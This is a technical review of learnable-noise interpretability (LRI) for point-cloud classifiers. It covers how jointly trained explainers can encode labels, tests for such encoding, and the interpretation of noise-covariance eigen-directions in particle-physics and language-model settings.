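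A frozen classifier has a clear advantage because it can't learn a code for the noise. The generator can still exploit the classifier's existing quirks by producing noise that pushes the prediction towards the right label. LRI-Gaussian's noise limits this because it has mean zero, so the effects of small displacements in opposite directions largely cancel. Training the generator to preserve the classifier's own prediction, right or wrong, would no longer reward noise that corrects the classifier's mistakes.

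### How the noise can encode the label

Encoding means that the explanation itself gives the classifier the label. In LRI, the generator receives the clean input, so it can predict the label and pass it to the classifier through the noise.

Suppose each input has 100 points on a circle of known radius, 50 in the left half and 50 in the right. The label depends on a complicated relation between the positions of all the points along the circle. The reference noise has variance 1 both along the circle and across it, which is enough to hide the relation. Training could then produce the following procedure.

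1. The generator reads the clean positions and works out the label.
2. If the label is "yes", it leaves the left half at the reference noise and halves the variance across the circle in the right half. If the label is "no", it does the reverse.
3. The classifier measures how far the points lie from the circle on each side. If the left half is noisier, it predicts "yes".

With 50 points on each side, this comparison gives the right answer about 99 per cent of the time. The noise map marks the right half as important for every "yes" and the left half for every "no", although the label depends equally on both halves. The classifier's prediction does depend on the noise. But the generator, which is itself unexplained, has found the relation that determines the label, and the map doesn't show that relation.

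This could happen in real data only if the classifier can estimate the noise level from a single noisy input. In ActsTrack it could compare hits with the detector layers. In SynMol it could use bond lengths, which barely vary within a bond type unless noise changes them. Fixing the mean of the noise at zero makes encoding harder. PointMap, the variant of PointMask that also learns the mean, could shift all points left for "yes" and right for "no".

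### What the penalty can prevent

In the example with the circle, each of the 50 quieter points has a divergence of ½(0.5 − 1 − ln 0.5), or 0.097 nats, from the reference noise, for a total of 4.8 nats. LRI divides this total by the number of points, so with β = 1 the penalty is 0.048. Making these points quieter lowers the cross-entropy from 0.69, the value for guessing between two equally likely labels, to less than 0.05. The penalty would outweigh this reduction only if β were above about 13, and Miao and colleagues searched values only up to 1 for their rankings.

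The penalty favors the code over the intended solution. If the classifier could detect the relation only when the variance along the circle was a quarter of the reference, all 100 points would need quieter noise, and the average penalty would be 0.32 nats per point, compared with 0.048 for the code.

A small enough divergence rules out a code, but it also rules out useful explanations. The divergence, summed over all points and averaged over inputs, limits how much information the displacements can contain about the input. A label with two equally likely values has 0.69 nats of information, so noise with a lower total can't transmit it reliably. But an explanation that gives each of an event's 23 muon hits a quarter of the reference variance in just one direction already has a total of 7.3 nats, so no setting of β could allow it and still exclude every code.

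The size of the reference noise probably matters more. If a classifier predicts well with reference noise on every point, a code can lower the loss only a little. LRI's reference noise is small, so the incentive to encode may be weak on an easy task. Training one classifier with reference noise on every point would measure this incentive, because a code could remove at most the loss that classifier still has. Wider noise would bring LRI closer to the information bottleneck but would also strengthen the incentive to encode.

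A less obvious kind of code would score well on the benchmark. Suppose the generator finds the two muon tracks and reduces the noise on their hits, and the classifier outputs "yes" whenever it detects a group of unusually precise hits. The ranking then matches the muon hits perfectly, but the classifier has learned nothing about the curvature of the tracks. Miao and colleagues use the same encoder for both networks on three of their four datasets, so the generator's layers also learn to predict the label and have most of what they would need to construct such a code.

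### Evidence from learned masks

Experiments have demonstrated encoding in methods that select features instead of adding noise. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied L2X and INVASE, which train a selector network and a predictor network together. The selector chooses a few features of each input, and the predictor classifies the input from those features alone.

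Jethani and colleagues used L2X to explain handwritten digits with a single pixel per image. Its predictor was right 96.0 per cent of the time, although one pixel contains very little information about a digit. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the class in its choice of pixel. Jethani and colleagues prove that this kind of encoding is optimal when the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty grows with the number of selected features. Under these conditions, an optimal selector never chooses more than one feature per input.

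To detect encoding, they trained a separate classifier, EVAL-X, on images in which each pixel had a 50 per cent chance of being hidden. This chance doesn't depend on the image, so the choice of pixels contains no information about the digit and EVAL-X can't learn a code from it. They then gave EVAL-X the pixels that each method had selected. Their own method, REAL-X, trains its predictor on random masks in the same way, while its selector learns to choose pixels that help this predictor. BASE-X is a control that uses REAL-X's optimisation technique but trains its selector and predictor together.

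| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor (%) | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X is the most informative, because the 30-point gap between them can be attributed to joint training. BASE-X represented some digits, such as 1 and 7, by selecting few or no pixels. On chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart, L2X's predictor reached 75.0 per cent but EVAL-X reached only 54.0, close to guessing. Two radiologists ranked the explanations of 50 X-rays by whether they contained enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the other three averaged between 2.29 and 3.57.

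This test works only if a separate evaluator is trained on random masks. Another common test, ROAR, trains a new classifier on the masked images that the explanation method produces. The new classifier can learn the same code, and the explanation will then pass the test. *Don't be fooled* (2023) also warns against retraining for this reason and uses one evaluator trained on random masks.

Joint training can also produce explanations that omit a feature that determines which other features matter. In Jethani and colleagues' simulated data, the sign of one feature determined which of two formulas produced the label. The selector could use this feature to choose the right formula's inputs without selecting the feature itself, because the predictor could identify the formula from the choice. L2X, INVASE and BASE-X selected the feature in only 24 to 62 per cent of cases, while REAL-X always selected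 it. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features, up to 10.7 per cent of its selections, compared with at most 3.1 per cent for INVASE. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) calls this omission problem feature leakage, in which a selection contains information about the values of features outside it, and distinguishes it from label leakage, in which the selection contains information about the label.

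### Defining and detecting encoding

A selection can predict the label without encoding it. In ActsTrack, only events with a Z boson contain its two muons, so even a perfect explanation would look different for "yes" and "no". Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, therefore define encoding through conditional dependence. An explanation encodes the label if someone who already knows the values of certain inputs can predict the label better after learning that the method selected those inputs.

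For example, suppose L2X selects a white pixel in the top left corner for every 7. The pixel's colour reveals almost nothing, because that corner is usually white for every digit, but its selection reveals that the digit is a 7. A selection that encodes nothing must include all the informative inputs that the method used to make it. A user can then interpret the selected values without considering why the method chose them.

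Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR, EVAL-X and a third score, FRESH, don't always rank explanations without encoding above those with it. This is compatible with EVAL-X's success on digits. EVAL-X measures how well the selected values predict the label, but it doesn't penalize additional information carried by the choice of inputs. An explanation that selects fairly useful inputs and also encodes the label can therefore score higher than a poor explanation without encoding. When the joint predictor is highly accurate, a low EVAL-X score is still strong evidence of encoding, but a high score doesn't rule it out.

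*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* introduces another score, STRIPE-X, that does rank the two kinds correctly, and applies it to a large language model's explanations for the sentiment of film reviews. The explanations encoded the sentiment even though the model was prompted to avoid this. Encoding can therefore occur without a jointly trained selector and predictor.

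### What carries over to continuous noise

The basic mechanism carries over to LRI-Gaussian. The generator receives the whole input, the classifier adapts to the generator's noise, and the circle example shows that LRI's loss can reward a code. The objection to retraining also carries over, because a new classifier trained on the generator's noisy clouds can also learn to compare the two halves of the circle. A deciding feature can stay hidden under noise for the same reason it can under a mask. For example, the generator could use one atom to choose which of two chemical groups gets less noise, and leave that atom at the reference noise.

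The proof about single features does not apply to LRI because it requires the predictor to see exactly which features the selector chose. Gaussian noise gives the classifier only one random displacement per point, so encoding the label in the noise levels requires many points or large differences between the levels. The accuracy figures are also only suggestive for LRI. L2X could reach 96 per cent with one pixel only by encoding the label, but an LRI classifier still receives every point near its original position and can often predict the label from those positions.

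LRI-Bernoulli is closer to the mask methods, but its penalty pulls the keep-probabilities towards 0.5 or 0.7, so most points usually remain. Deleted hits also leave no visible gap, unlike hidden pixels in an image. However, Miao and colleagues use soft masks that scale the messages between neighbouring hits, so the strength of the messages gives the classifier fairly direct information about the mask. GSAT and similar graph networks also train a classifier on masks that another part of the model produces, so the same concern applies to them.

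### Accuracy and stability in LRI's favour

Miao and colleagues defend joint training partly on the grounds that it never lowers accuracy. These are classification AUCs on test data.

| Dataset and architecture | Ordinary training | LRI-Bernoulli | LRI-Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActsTrack, Point Transformer | 96.75 ± 0.21 | 97.39 ± 0.27 | 98.04 ± 0.54 |
| ActsTrack, EGNN | 97.45 ± 0.52 | 98.52 ± 0.35 | 98.85 ± 0.14 |
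| Tau3Mu, Point Transformer | 86.20 ± 0.13 | 86.44 ± 0.08 | 86.03 ± 0.37 |
| SynMol, DGCNN | 99.95 ± 0.03 | 99.82 ± 0.15 | 99.98 ± 0.01 |
| SynMol, Point Transformer | 98.14 ± 0.42 | 97.93 ± 0.46 | 98.80 ± 0.31 |

LRI-Bernoulli does slightly worse than ordinary training on SynMol, and LRI-Gaussian does slightly worse in one Tau3Mu setting, so "never" is slightly too strong. The losses are at most 0.21 points, which is within the usual variation between runs, so a user loses almost no accuracy. But high accuracy is not evidence against encoding, because a model that encodes successfully also predicts well.

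The stability of the rankings is better evidence. Across five random seeds on ActsTrack, the AUC of LRI-Gaussian's rankings has a standard deviation of 0.34 to 1.50, depending on the architecture. For BernMask-P, which trains a mask generator for a frozen classifier, the standard deviation is 2.64 to 27.63. A code based on the left and right halves of an event is arbitrary, so different seeds should produce different codes, none of which would match the muon hits. LRI-Gaussian's AUCs of 93 to 95 therefore rule out an arbitrary code as the main source of its rankings.

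Consistent results across seeds don't rule out a classifier that responds to the precision of the muon hits instead of their positions. Every seed could arrive at that solution, because the muon hits are the obvious ones to mark. Zhu and colleagues' finding that gradient methods also locate muon hits better in LRI's classifiers is evidence against this, since these methods don't use the learned noise. The evidence is weaker on PLBind, where removing LRI's top-ranked amino acids has little more effect than removing random ones. Two rankings can also have the same AUC but order the muon hits differently, so comparing the rankings of individual events across seeds would be a stricter test of stability.

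Miao and colleagues also try an alternative schedule in which they train the classifier first. This should reduce the risk of encoding, because the classifier can already predict the label from positions and a code would help it less. But both networks then train together, so a code could still develop. They keep the classifier almost frozen in this phase only in their experiment on noise directions.

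### Tests for encoding in learned noise

Miao and colleagues did not test for encoding directly. Several tests could show whether a classifier relies on the muon tracks or on the noise.

| Test | Classifier that reads the tracks | Classifier that reads the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Same small noise on every hit | Stays accurate | Falls towards guessing |
| Noise from an event with the other label | Loses some accuracy | Tends to predict the other event's label |
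| Low noise on a few background hits in a "no" event | Still predicts "no" | May predict "yes" |

The easiest test is to give every hit the same small amount of noise. This removes all differences in noise between hits while leaving the tracks readable. A drop in accuracy could also mean that the classifier responds badly to a noise pattern it hasn't trained on, so stable accuracy would be more informative than a drop.

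Swapping noise between events gives a more specific prediction. Hits in different events don't correspond, so each hit could take the covariance matrix of the nearest hit in the other event. This harms even a classifier that uses the tracks, because some muon hits now receive more noise. Swapping noise between two events with the same label is a suitable control, because it disrupts the noise similarly but preserves any code for the label. If accuracy falls much further when the labels differ, the noise carries the label. In the circle example, swaps between different labels would reduce accuracy from 99 per cent to about 1 per cent, while swaps within a label would not change it.

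Another option is to adapt EVAL-X to noise. A separate classifier would train on events in which each hit has a random covariance matrix unrelated to the event, and would then classify events with the generator's noise. The random matrices should cover the sizes and shapes that the generator produces, or the new classifier will also be tested on unfamiliar inputs. Independent draws for 109 hits would almost never give low noise to all the muon hits and no others, so some training events should have low noise along whole tracks, chosen without regard to the label. Low accuracy would suggest encoding, but Puli and colleagues' result shows that good accuracy would not rule it out.

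One could also avoid the problem during training, as REAL-X does. The classifier would train only on noise unrelated to the event, and the generator would learn which noise this classifier tolerates. This would prepare the classifier for noisy inputs without letting it learn the generator's code. It would still be a new classifier, so a physicist who has to approve an existing one would need to freeze the existing one and accept the risk that noisy inputs are unfamiliar to it. Accuracy might also fall. On the digits, REAL-X's predictor reached 93.8 per cent with its selected pixels, compared with 97.8 per cent for an ordinary classifier with the whole image.

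## What the eigenvectors of the noise mean

If tests for encoding give a physicist reason to trust the noise, its covariance matrices can be used for more than ranking the hits. Miao and colleagues point out that the eigenvectors of Σ_v also show how the effect of moving point v depends on direction. An eigenvector used in this way is called an eigen-direction. Other researchers take eigen-directions from matrices that measure sensitivity instead of noise, where the largest eigenvalue has the opposite meaning.

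### One ellipse from two matrices

The ellipse from the introduction has variance 4 along the rising diagonal and variance 1 perpendicular to it. The diagonal is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, which in learned noise is the direction in which moving the hit does the least harm.

A sensitivity matrix, such as the Hessian of the loss or the Fisher information, measures how strongly the output or the loss responds to a small displacement. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which moving the hit does the most harm. With a reference variance of σ = 4, the small-noise formula produces the ellipse when the loss has no curvature along the diagonal and a curvature of 0.75β across it.

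| | Along the diagonal, (1, 1) | Across it, (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue of the noise covariance Σ | 4, the largest | 1, the smallest |
| Eigenvalue of the Hessian H | 0, the smallest | 0.75β, the largest |
| Effect of moving the hit | Least | Most |

Σ_v and Σ_v⁻¹ have the same eigenvectors, so they are easy to confuse. Miao and colleagues describe the noise by the ellipses {x : xᵀΣ_v x < θ}. In the example with θ = 4, the ellipse has a half-axis of 1 along the rising diagonal and 2 across it, so it is longest where the noise is smallest. The formula needs Σ_v⁻¹ in place of Σ_v to give the contours of the noise. In their experiments, they correctly take the eigenvector of Σ_v with the largest eigenvalue as the harmless direction.

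In directions between the axes, the standard deviation of the noise is larger than the distance to the one-standard-deviation contour. In the example, the horizontal coordinate of the noise has a standard deviation of √2.5, or 1.58 mm, but a hit that moves exactly horizontally crosses the contour after 1.26 mm. The larger figure includes draws in which the hit also moves upwards, which partly cancels the harm of moving right, so the smaller figure is the better guide to a purely horizontal shift.

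### Directions depend on the units

MacKay (2006) argues in *The Humble Gaussian Distribution* that the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix have no fundamental status, because changing the units of one coordinate stretches the distribution along that coordinate and can change the directions of the eigenvectors. His example is a survey of animals in which mass has a variance of 10,000 kg², length has a variance of 1 m² and their covariance is 70 kg m. If one ignores the units, the eigenvalues are about 10,000 and 0.5, and the first eigenvector points almost exactly along the mass axis. If the lengths of the same animals are given in centimetres, both variances are 10,000 and the covariance is 7,000. The eigenvalues are then 17,000 and 3,000, and the eigenvectors lie at 45 degrees to the axes.

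With the units included, the equation for an eigenvector has no solution, because one row requires an eigenvalue in square kilograms and the other an eigenvalue in square metres. MacKay counts the determinant among the meaningful properties of such a matrix, which fits its usefulness as a ranking score. He also accepts that eigenvectors can be meaningful in other settings. Three masses joined by springs have real patterns of vibration, but finding them requires the masses as well as the stiffness of the springs. Eigen-directions similarly need a second matrix, a metric, that defines the size of a step in each direction.

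LRI uses the reference noise N(0, σI) as its metric, so one unit of every coordinate counts as equally large. This is reasonable for ActsTrack and SynMol, whose coordinates are all lengths, but the two coordinates in Tau3Mu have no obvious common unit. Particle physicists often combine them into a single distance, and interpreting directions in Tau3Mu relies on this convention. With reference noise N(0, S), one could instead solve Σe = λSe to find the directions in which the learned noise is largest or smallest compared with S. Converting both matrices to new units then leaves the result unchanged. The choice of S still affects the result, but it is explicit.

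A change of units affects the long axis less than the short one. Suppose a classifier depends only on x₁ + x₂. Moving a hit along (1, −1) leaves the sum unchanged in any units, so training with new units would give the same long axis. The short axis is (1, 1) in the original units. Training with x₁ in a unit ten times smaller would give a short axis of (0.01, 1) after conversion back to the original units, which is almost the x₂ direction.

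This protection weakens if the long axis is only fairly harmless. If the curvature along (1, −1) is a tenth of the curvature along (1, 1), the same change of units turns the long axis by about 6 degrees. If the ratio is one half, the axis turns by about 26 degrees. A finding that sensitivity along some direction is nearly zero is therefore fairly reliable, but "the most sensitive direction" has no meaning without a natural unit.

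### Equal eigenvalues leave a direction undetermined

When two eigenvalues are equal, every direction in the plane of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector. Software still returns two particular directions, but rounding or chance in training determines which two. Nearly equal eigenvalues cause almost the same problem. An error of 0.1 in the covariance between the two axes turns the eigenvectors by about 2 degrees if the noise variances are 4 and 1, but by about 32 degrees if they are 4 and 3.9.

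This problem should often arise with LRI-Gaussian in three dimensions, since small noise has no single long axis when there are only two classes. The plane at right angles to the gradient is well defined, but the long axis that software returns is an arbitrary direction within it. An eigen-ratio close to 1 is a warning sign, because the second-largest eigenvalue is then almost as big as the largest. A user can also train several generators and check whether their long axes agree or scatter within a plane.

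A related mistake is to interpret the individual columns of a matrix that produces the covariance. In LRI, the directional part of the noise is a₁U_vU_vᵀ. Replacing U_v with U_vR for any rotation R leaves this product unchanged, so the individual columns of U_v have no meaning of their own. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) gives a similar warning about language models, describing regions of a model's hidden states by Gaussians, each with its own covariance. The columns that produce such a covariance define a subspace in which the hidden states vary, so a step along a single column may not follow the main direction of variation.

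### Curved paths and directions without a sign

An eigenvector gives a straight direction, but the path along which a hit can move without harm may be curved. Suppose a muon's track has a radius of 1,000 mm. A hit that moves t mm along the tangent ends up about t²/2,000 mm from the track, which is 1 mm after 45 mm. If the classifier tolerates a deviation of only 1 mm, the hit can move at most about 45 mm along the tangent, although it could move much further along the track. Gaussian noise can't follow the curve either, so its long axis can give the correct direction at the hit but underestimate how far the hit could move.

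An eigenvector also has no sign, because if e is an eigenvector, so is −e, with the same eigenvalue. Like noise tolerance in general, and unlike a gradient, it can't show whether a move raises or lowers the prediction. A user can find out by moving the hit slightly in both directions along the axis and running the classifier each time.

The same check can reveal a one-sided limit. If a hit can move 10 mm outwards but only 1 mm inwards before the prediction changes, zero-mean Gaussian noise has to be small enough for the inward limit, so the direction looks sensitive on both sides.

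### Testing a model's directions on human observers

A sensitivity matrix describes how a model responds to very small changes. It takes an experiment to find out whether its directions still matter for larger changes, or for anyone other than the model. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, ran such an experiment on models of human vision. If a model computes responses f(x) to an image x, and each response has independent noise of equal size, the Fisher information is J = DᵀD, where D contains the derivatives of the responses with respect to the pixels. An observer who relies on these responses can't reliably detect a distortion in direction u until its size reaches at least

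b √(uᵀJ⁻¹u),

where b is a constant that depends on the noise and on the experiment. The inverse of J occupies the place that the noise covariance has in LRI. Along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue λ, the limit is b/√λ, so the largest eigenvalue gives the lowest threshold. If the largest eigenvalue is 100 times the smallest, the model predicts thresholds that differ by a factor of 10.

For a photograph, J is too large to store, so Berardino and colleagues found the most noticeable distortion by multiplying a random image by J many times. Each multiplication amplifies the direction with the largest eigenvalue most. They then subtracted that eigenvalue from the diagonal of J and repeated the procedure to find the least noticeable distortion.

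They did this for six photographs and each model. On every trial, an observer viewed the original and the distorted photograph for one second each, in random order, and chose the one that looked more distorted. Each distortion was tested in 120 trials, and its threshold was the size at which the observer was right 75 per cent of the time. To score a model, they divided the threshold of the distortion the model predicts is least noticeable by the threshold of the one it predicts is most noticeable, then averaged the logarithm of this ratio. A high score means people also find the first distortion harder to see than the second.

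In a test with ten observers, early layers of VGG16, a network trained to recognise objects, scored higher than its deep layers. People could easily see the distortions to which the deep layers responded most strongly. The deep layers scored lower because people could also see many of the changes that these layers barely responded to.

Berardino and colleagues then trained several models to predict human ratings of distorted images, and tested the models' directions on 19 observers. Four of the models imitate an early stage of the human visual system, the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), each in less detail than the last. Gain control means that a response adapts to the brightness or contrast of its surroundings.

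| Model | Correlation with ratings | How well its directions matched human thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Generic four-layer network, 436,908 parameters | 0.86 | Somewhat worse than early VGG16 layers |
| VGG16 with 13 newly fitted weights | 0.84 | Somewhat worse than early VGG16 layers |
| Full LGN model, 12 parameters | 0.82 | Better than every VGG16 layer |
| LGN model without one of two channels | 0.83 | Better than every VGG16 layer |
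| Same, without contrast gain control | 0.74 | Better than every VGG16 layer |
| Same, without any gain control | 0.66 | Worst of the four LGN models |

The generic network predicted the ratings slightly better than the full LGN model, but its eigen-directions matched human vision much less closely. Accuracy on the training task is therefore poor evidence that a model's directions are right. LRI classifiers that predict equally well could also differ in the quality of their directions, so their long axes would be worth comparing.

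The test uses only the two extreme eigenvectors, so it can't separate models that share these two but differ elsewhere, as Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024) note in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*. For two models with Fisher matrices I_A and I_B, an existing method solves I_A e = λI_B e to find the distortions for which the models' sensitivities differ most. Here too, a second matrix provides the metric. Feather and colleagues extend the idea to any number of models. They take the logarithm of the ratio of each model's sensitivities to two distortions, u and v, and choose the pair for which this number varies most between models.

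Feather and colleagues applied the method to the four LGN models, scaling the two distortions for each model so that it was equally sensitive to both. Both distortions were visible when scaled for the full model or for the model without gain control. When they were scaled for either of the two intermediate models, one was obvious and the other invisible. This favours the full model, as in the earlier experiment, but it also favours the model without gain control, which had done worst of the four there. One likely reason is that a single pair of distortions tests only one ratio of sensitivities, which a poor model can get right. Feather and colleagues also judged visibility by looking at the pictures, without measuring thresholds.

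### Following the directions across images of digits

One way to deal with a curved path is to take a short step, recompute the directions and step again. Grementieri and Fioresi (2022), in *Model-Centric Data Manifold*, did this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. They used the local data matrix

G(x) = E[∇ln p(y|x) ∇ln p(y|x)ᵀ],

where the gradients are with respect to the pixels and the average runs over the classes y, weighted by the classifier's own probabilities. This is the Fisher information with respect to the input. With ten classes it has at most nine eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues, and moving in any of the remaining directions, at least 775 of them, leaves the prediction unchanged for small steps.

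Grementieri and Fioresi prove that, for networks with ReLU activations, the sensitive directions at neighbouring points fit together into surfaces, which they call leaves. The proof assumes that the number of sensitive directions is the same everywhere. A leaf is flat within any region where the network is linear, because the gradients of the class scores are constant there, and its directions change where it crosses into another linear region.

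Moving across the leaves corresponds to moving along the long axes of learned noise. Grementieri and Fioresi picked a random direction and, at every step, kept only the part that G maps to zero. The images filled with noise until a person could no longer recognise the digit, while the classifier stayed confident of the original class. The harmless directions therefore remained harmless well beyond a single small step. But the noisy appearance of the images is weak evidence about the classifier, because almost any random direction in 784 dimensions looks like noise. Measuring the classifier's confidence along a random path without the projection would be a useful control.

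To move along a leaf, Grementieri and Fioresi stepped toward another test image and kept only the part of each step that lay in the sensitive directions. Within 5,000 steps, the paths connected digits of different classes, passing through ambiguous shapes for which the classifier gave every class a low probability. The paths also reached mirrored digits that resemble the letters E and P. Even after 10,000 steps, paths that started from one of the noisy images reached only a noisy version of the clean digit. Grementieri and Fioresi conclude that real digits lie on a single leaf and that leaves differ in how much noise their images contain. The paths only approximate a leaf, since the procedure takes steps of finite size and doesn't correct for drift.

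This result has two limitations. The experiment used a partly trained classifier, because G is almost zero for many images once training has finished. This is the effect of confidence on the Fisher information, and it leaves the eigenvectors of a well-trained classifier poorly determined. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the paths looked much like a simple blend of the two images and were hard to interpret.

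### Sensitive directions in language models

The coordinates of a hidden state in a language model have no physical unit. Researchers still look for directions to which a model is especially sensitive, hoping that these correspond to the features it computes with. They usually test a candidate direction by moving a hidden state along it and checking whether the model's next-word prediction changes more than it does for a random direction. The result depends on how they draw the random direction.

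Suppose the response has curvature 4 in one direction and 1 in the other, and real hidden states have variances of 9 and 1 in the same two directions. The average curvature is 2.5 under round noise, which has equal variance in both directions, and 3.7 under noise with the data's covariance, which lies mostly in the first direction. The response therefore looks 60 per cent more sensitive to a candidate direction with curvature 4 than to round noise, but only 8 per cent more sensitive to it than to noise that matches the data.

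In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) measured this effect in a small version of GPT-2, on about 2 million tokens (words or parts of words). They moved hidden states in the middle of the network by distances of up to 101. For comparison, two real hidden states are about 82 apart on average. Directions drawn from a Gaussian with the data's covariance changed the predictions much more than directions drawn uniformly at random. Moving along the difference between two real hidden states had almost the same effect as moving along the difference between two draws from that Gaussian.

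Lee and Heimersheim corrected an earlier finding by Heimersheim and Mendel that moving towards a real hidden state has a larger effect than moving towards an artificial one. Both moves subtract part of the original hidden state, and this subtraction changes the output a lot. When Lee and Heimersheim used directions that left out the original state, the difference in effect between real and artificial states nearly vanished.

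The new baseline also changed a result about sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Replacing a hidden state with this reconstruction had seemed to do far more damage than a random error of the same size. The damage was about the same as that from random errors matching the data's covariance, though it still varied between layers. The dictionary's directions all had more effect than round noise, but only some had more than the matched noise. In a longer forum post on these experiments, Daniel (2024) adds that sparser dictionaries may seem more influential only because their directions align better with those in which hidden states vary most. LRI's reference noise is round, so a study of its directions should also include a baseline with the data's covariance.

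Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, test whether any matrix can describe such sensitivities. They rotate a hidden state in an early layer towards a direction until the change near the end of the network crosses a threshold, and then do the same for mixtures of two directions. If a₁ and b₁ are the amounts of each direction that reach the threshold alone, the mixtures (a, b) that just reach it lie close to the curve

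(a/a₁)^p + (b/b₁)^p = 1.

With p = 2 the curve is an ellipse, as a covariance or sensitivity matrix implies. With p above 2 the curve bulges outwards, so the model tolerates mixtures better than an ellipse would predict. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B.

| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between contrasting prompts, such as "he" and "she" | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
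| Most active directions of a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| Directions optimised for a large effect | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Eigenvectors of the data's covariance | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Averaged differences between random hidden states | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Round random directions | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The values for contrasting prompts also stayed above 2 in five other language models. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated these directions towards random ones, p fell from about 2.4 to 2. The eigenvectors of the data's covariance behave like random directions in this test, which supports MacKay's doubts about their status.

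At p = 2.3, an even mixture of two directions needs a push only about 5 per cent larger than an ellipse predicts. A more important limit is that a matrix has no more perpendicular eigenvectors than the space has dimensions, and language models probably represent more features than that. Even in a plane, if a model is equally sensitive to three features 60 degrees apart, adding up their squared effects gives a multiple of the identity matrix. Every direction is then an eigenvector, so the eigenvectors identify none of the three features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim caution that a high p isn't enough to identify a feature, since a preliminary search for directions with high p also found some that did not behave like features.

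An artificial hidden state can match the data's covariance and still not be equivalent to a real one. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) drew artificial states from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of real ones in three language models. At the best layer of each model, the growth in a state's length over the following computation separated real from artificial states with an AUC of 96.5 to 99.7. This is compatible with Lee and Heimersheim's result, because they compared directions of movement from real states, while Finlayson and colleagues compared the states themselves. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also reports that artificial states lack the plateaus around real ones, where small movements have little effect.

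Finlayson and colleagues found that pairs of real states usually lie in separate basins. Moving within a basin changes the later layers relatively little, but a small movement at the barrier between two basins changes them a lot. A sensitivity matrix computed at the bottom of a basin can't show how far away the barrier is. Learned noise can respond to a barrier if the noise is wide enough to reach it. If a point cloud classifier has similar barriers beyond the range of LRI's noise, a user could find them by moving a hit along each axis in steps until the prediction changes.

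## Testing noise directions against particle tracks

Eigen-directions are usually hard to check because the right answer is unknown, but for particle tracks it is available. If a classifier has learned to recognise muon tracks, the harmless direction for a muon hit should be the muon's direction of travel, which the simulator records. Miao and colleagues used this to test the long axes of LRI's noise on ActsTrack. They also claim that they can infer the strength of the detector's magnetic field from the shape of the noise.

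### Why moving a hit along its track matters less

A magnetic field pushes a moving charged particle sideways, at right angles to both the field and the particle's velocity. This push, the Lorentz force, turns the particle without changing its speed. The field in ActsTrack runs parallel to the beam, the z axis, so in the x-y plane a muon follows an arc of a circle with radius

R = p/(0.3B).

Here R is in metres, B is the field strength in tesla (T) and p is the momentum component in the x-y plane, in GeV. A Z boson at rest decays into two muons, each with a momentum of about 45 GeV. If these muons leave at right angles to the beam, their tracks have a radius of 75 m at 2 T and 7.5 m at 20 T.

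At 2 T, the track of such a muon is almost straight, bulging only 1.7 mm from a straight line between the collision and a point 1 m away. The momentum is calculated from the size of this bulge. If a hit in the middle moves 1 mm across the track, the bulge becomes 0.7 or 2.7 mm, and the apparent momentum changes from 45 GeV to about 112 or 28 GeV. If the hit instead moves 1 mm along the tangent, it ends up about 7 nanometres from the track. A classifier that depends on the curvature should therefore tolerate far more noise along the track than across it. Miao and colleagues make the same argument without numbers, saying that a small shift along the track may hardly change its radius.

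A classifier that only checks whether several hits lie on a line through the collision would also tolerate movement along that line, so the prediction could hold even if the classifier doesn't measure curvature.

### How the experiment differs from the ranking tests

Miao and colleagues used quite different settings from those in their ranking tests on the same kind of event.

| Setting | Ranking tests on ActsTrack | Direction experiment |
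|---|---|---|
| Architecture | DGCNN, Point Transformer and EGNN | DGCNN |
| Magnetic field | 2 T | 2 to 20 T in steps of 2 T |
| Noise covariance | 3 × 3 | 2 × 2, in the x-y plane |
| Feature of each hit | The constant 1 | Unit position vector |
| Penalty weight β | 0.01, 0.1 or 1 | 10 |
| Scaling constant c | 200 or 300 | 100 |
| Encoders | Shared by generator and classifier | Separate |
| Dropout | 20 per cent | None |
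| Training | Both networks together, sometimes after training the classifier alone | Classifier for 100 passes, then generator for 500 |

Dropout randomly switches off part of a network during training. The smaller scaling constant makes the reference noise two to three times as wide as in the ranking tests, but the larger penalty weight has a stronger, opposite effect on the shape of the ellipses. If the penalty is averaged over the hits in the same way, the small-noise formula gives rounder ellipses here than at any of the ranking settings for the same loss curvature.

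The classifier hardly changes while the generator trains. Its learning rate in this phase is 0.00000001, compared with 0.001 in the ranking tests. A dataset the size of ActsTrack needs about 18 updates per pass, so 500 passes make about 9,000 updates, and no weight can change by much more than 0.0001. The generator is therefore explaining a practically finished classifier, and there is little room for the two networks to learn a code for the label.

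The detector's layers form rings around the beam, so moving a muon hit along its track takes it off its layer, while moving it sideways keeps it close to the layer. A frozen classifier may respond badly to hits in impossible positions off the layers. If it reacted mainly to these positions, it would cause the generator to reduce the noise along the track. This reaction therefore can't explain the predicted result, in which the long axes of the noise follow the tracks.

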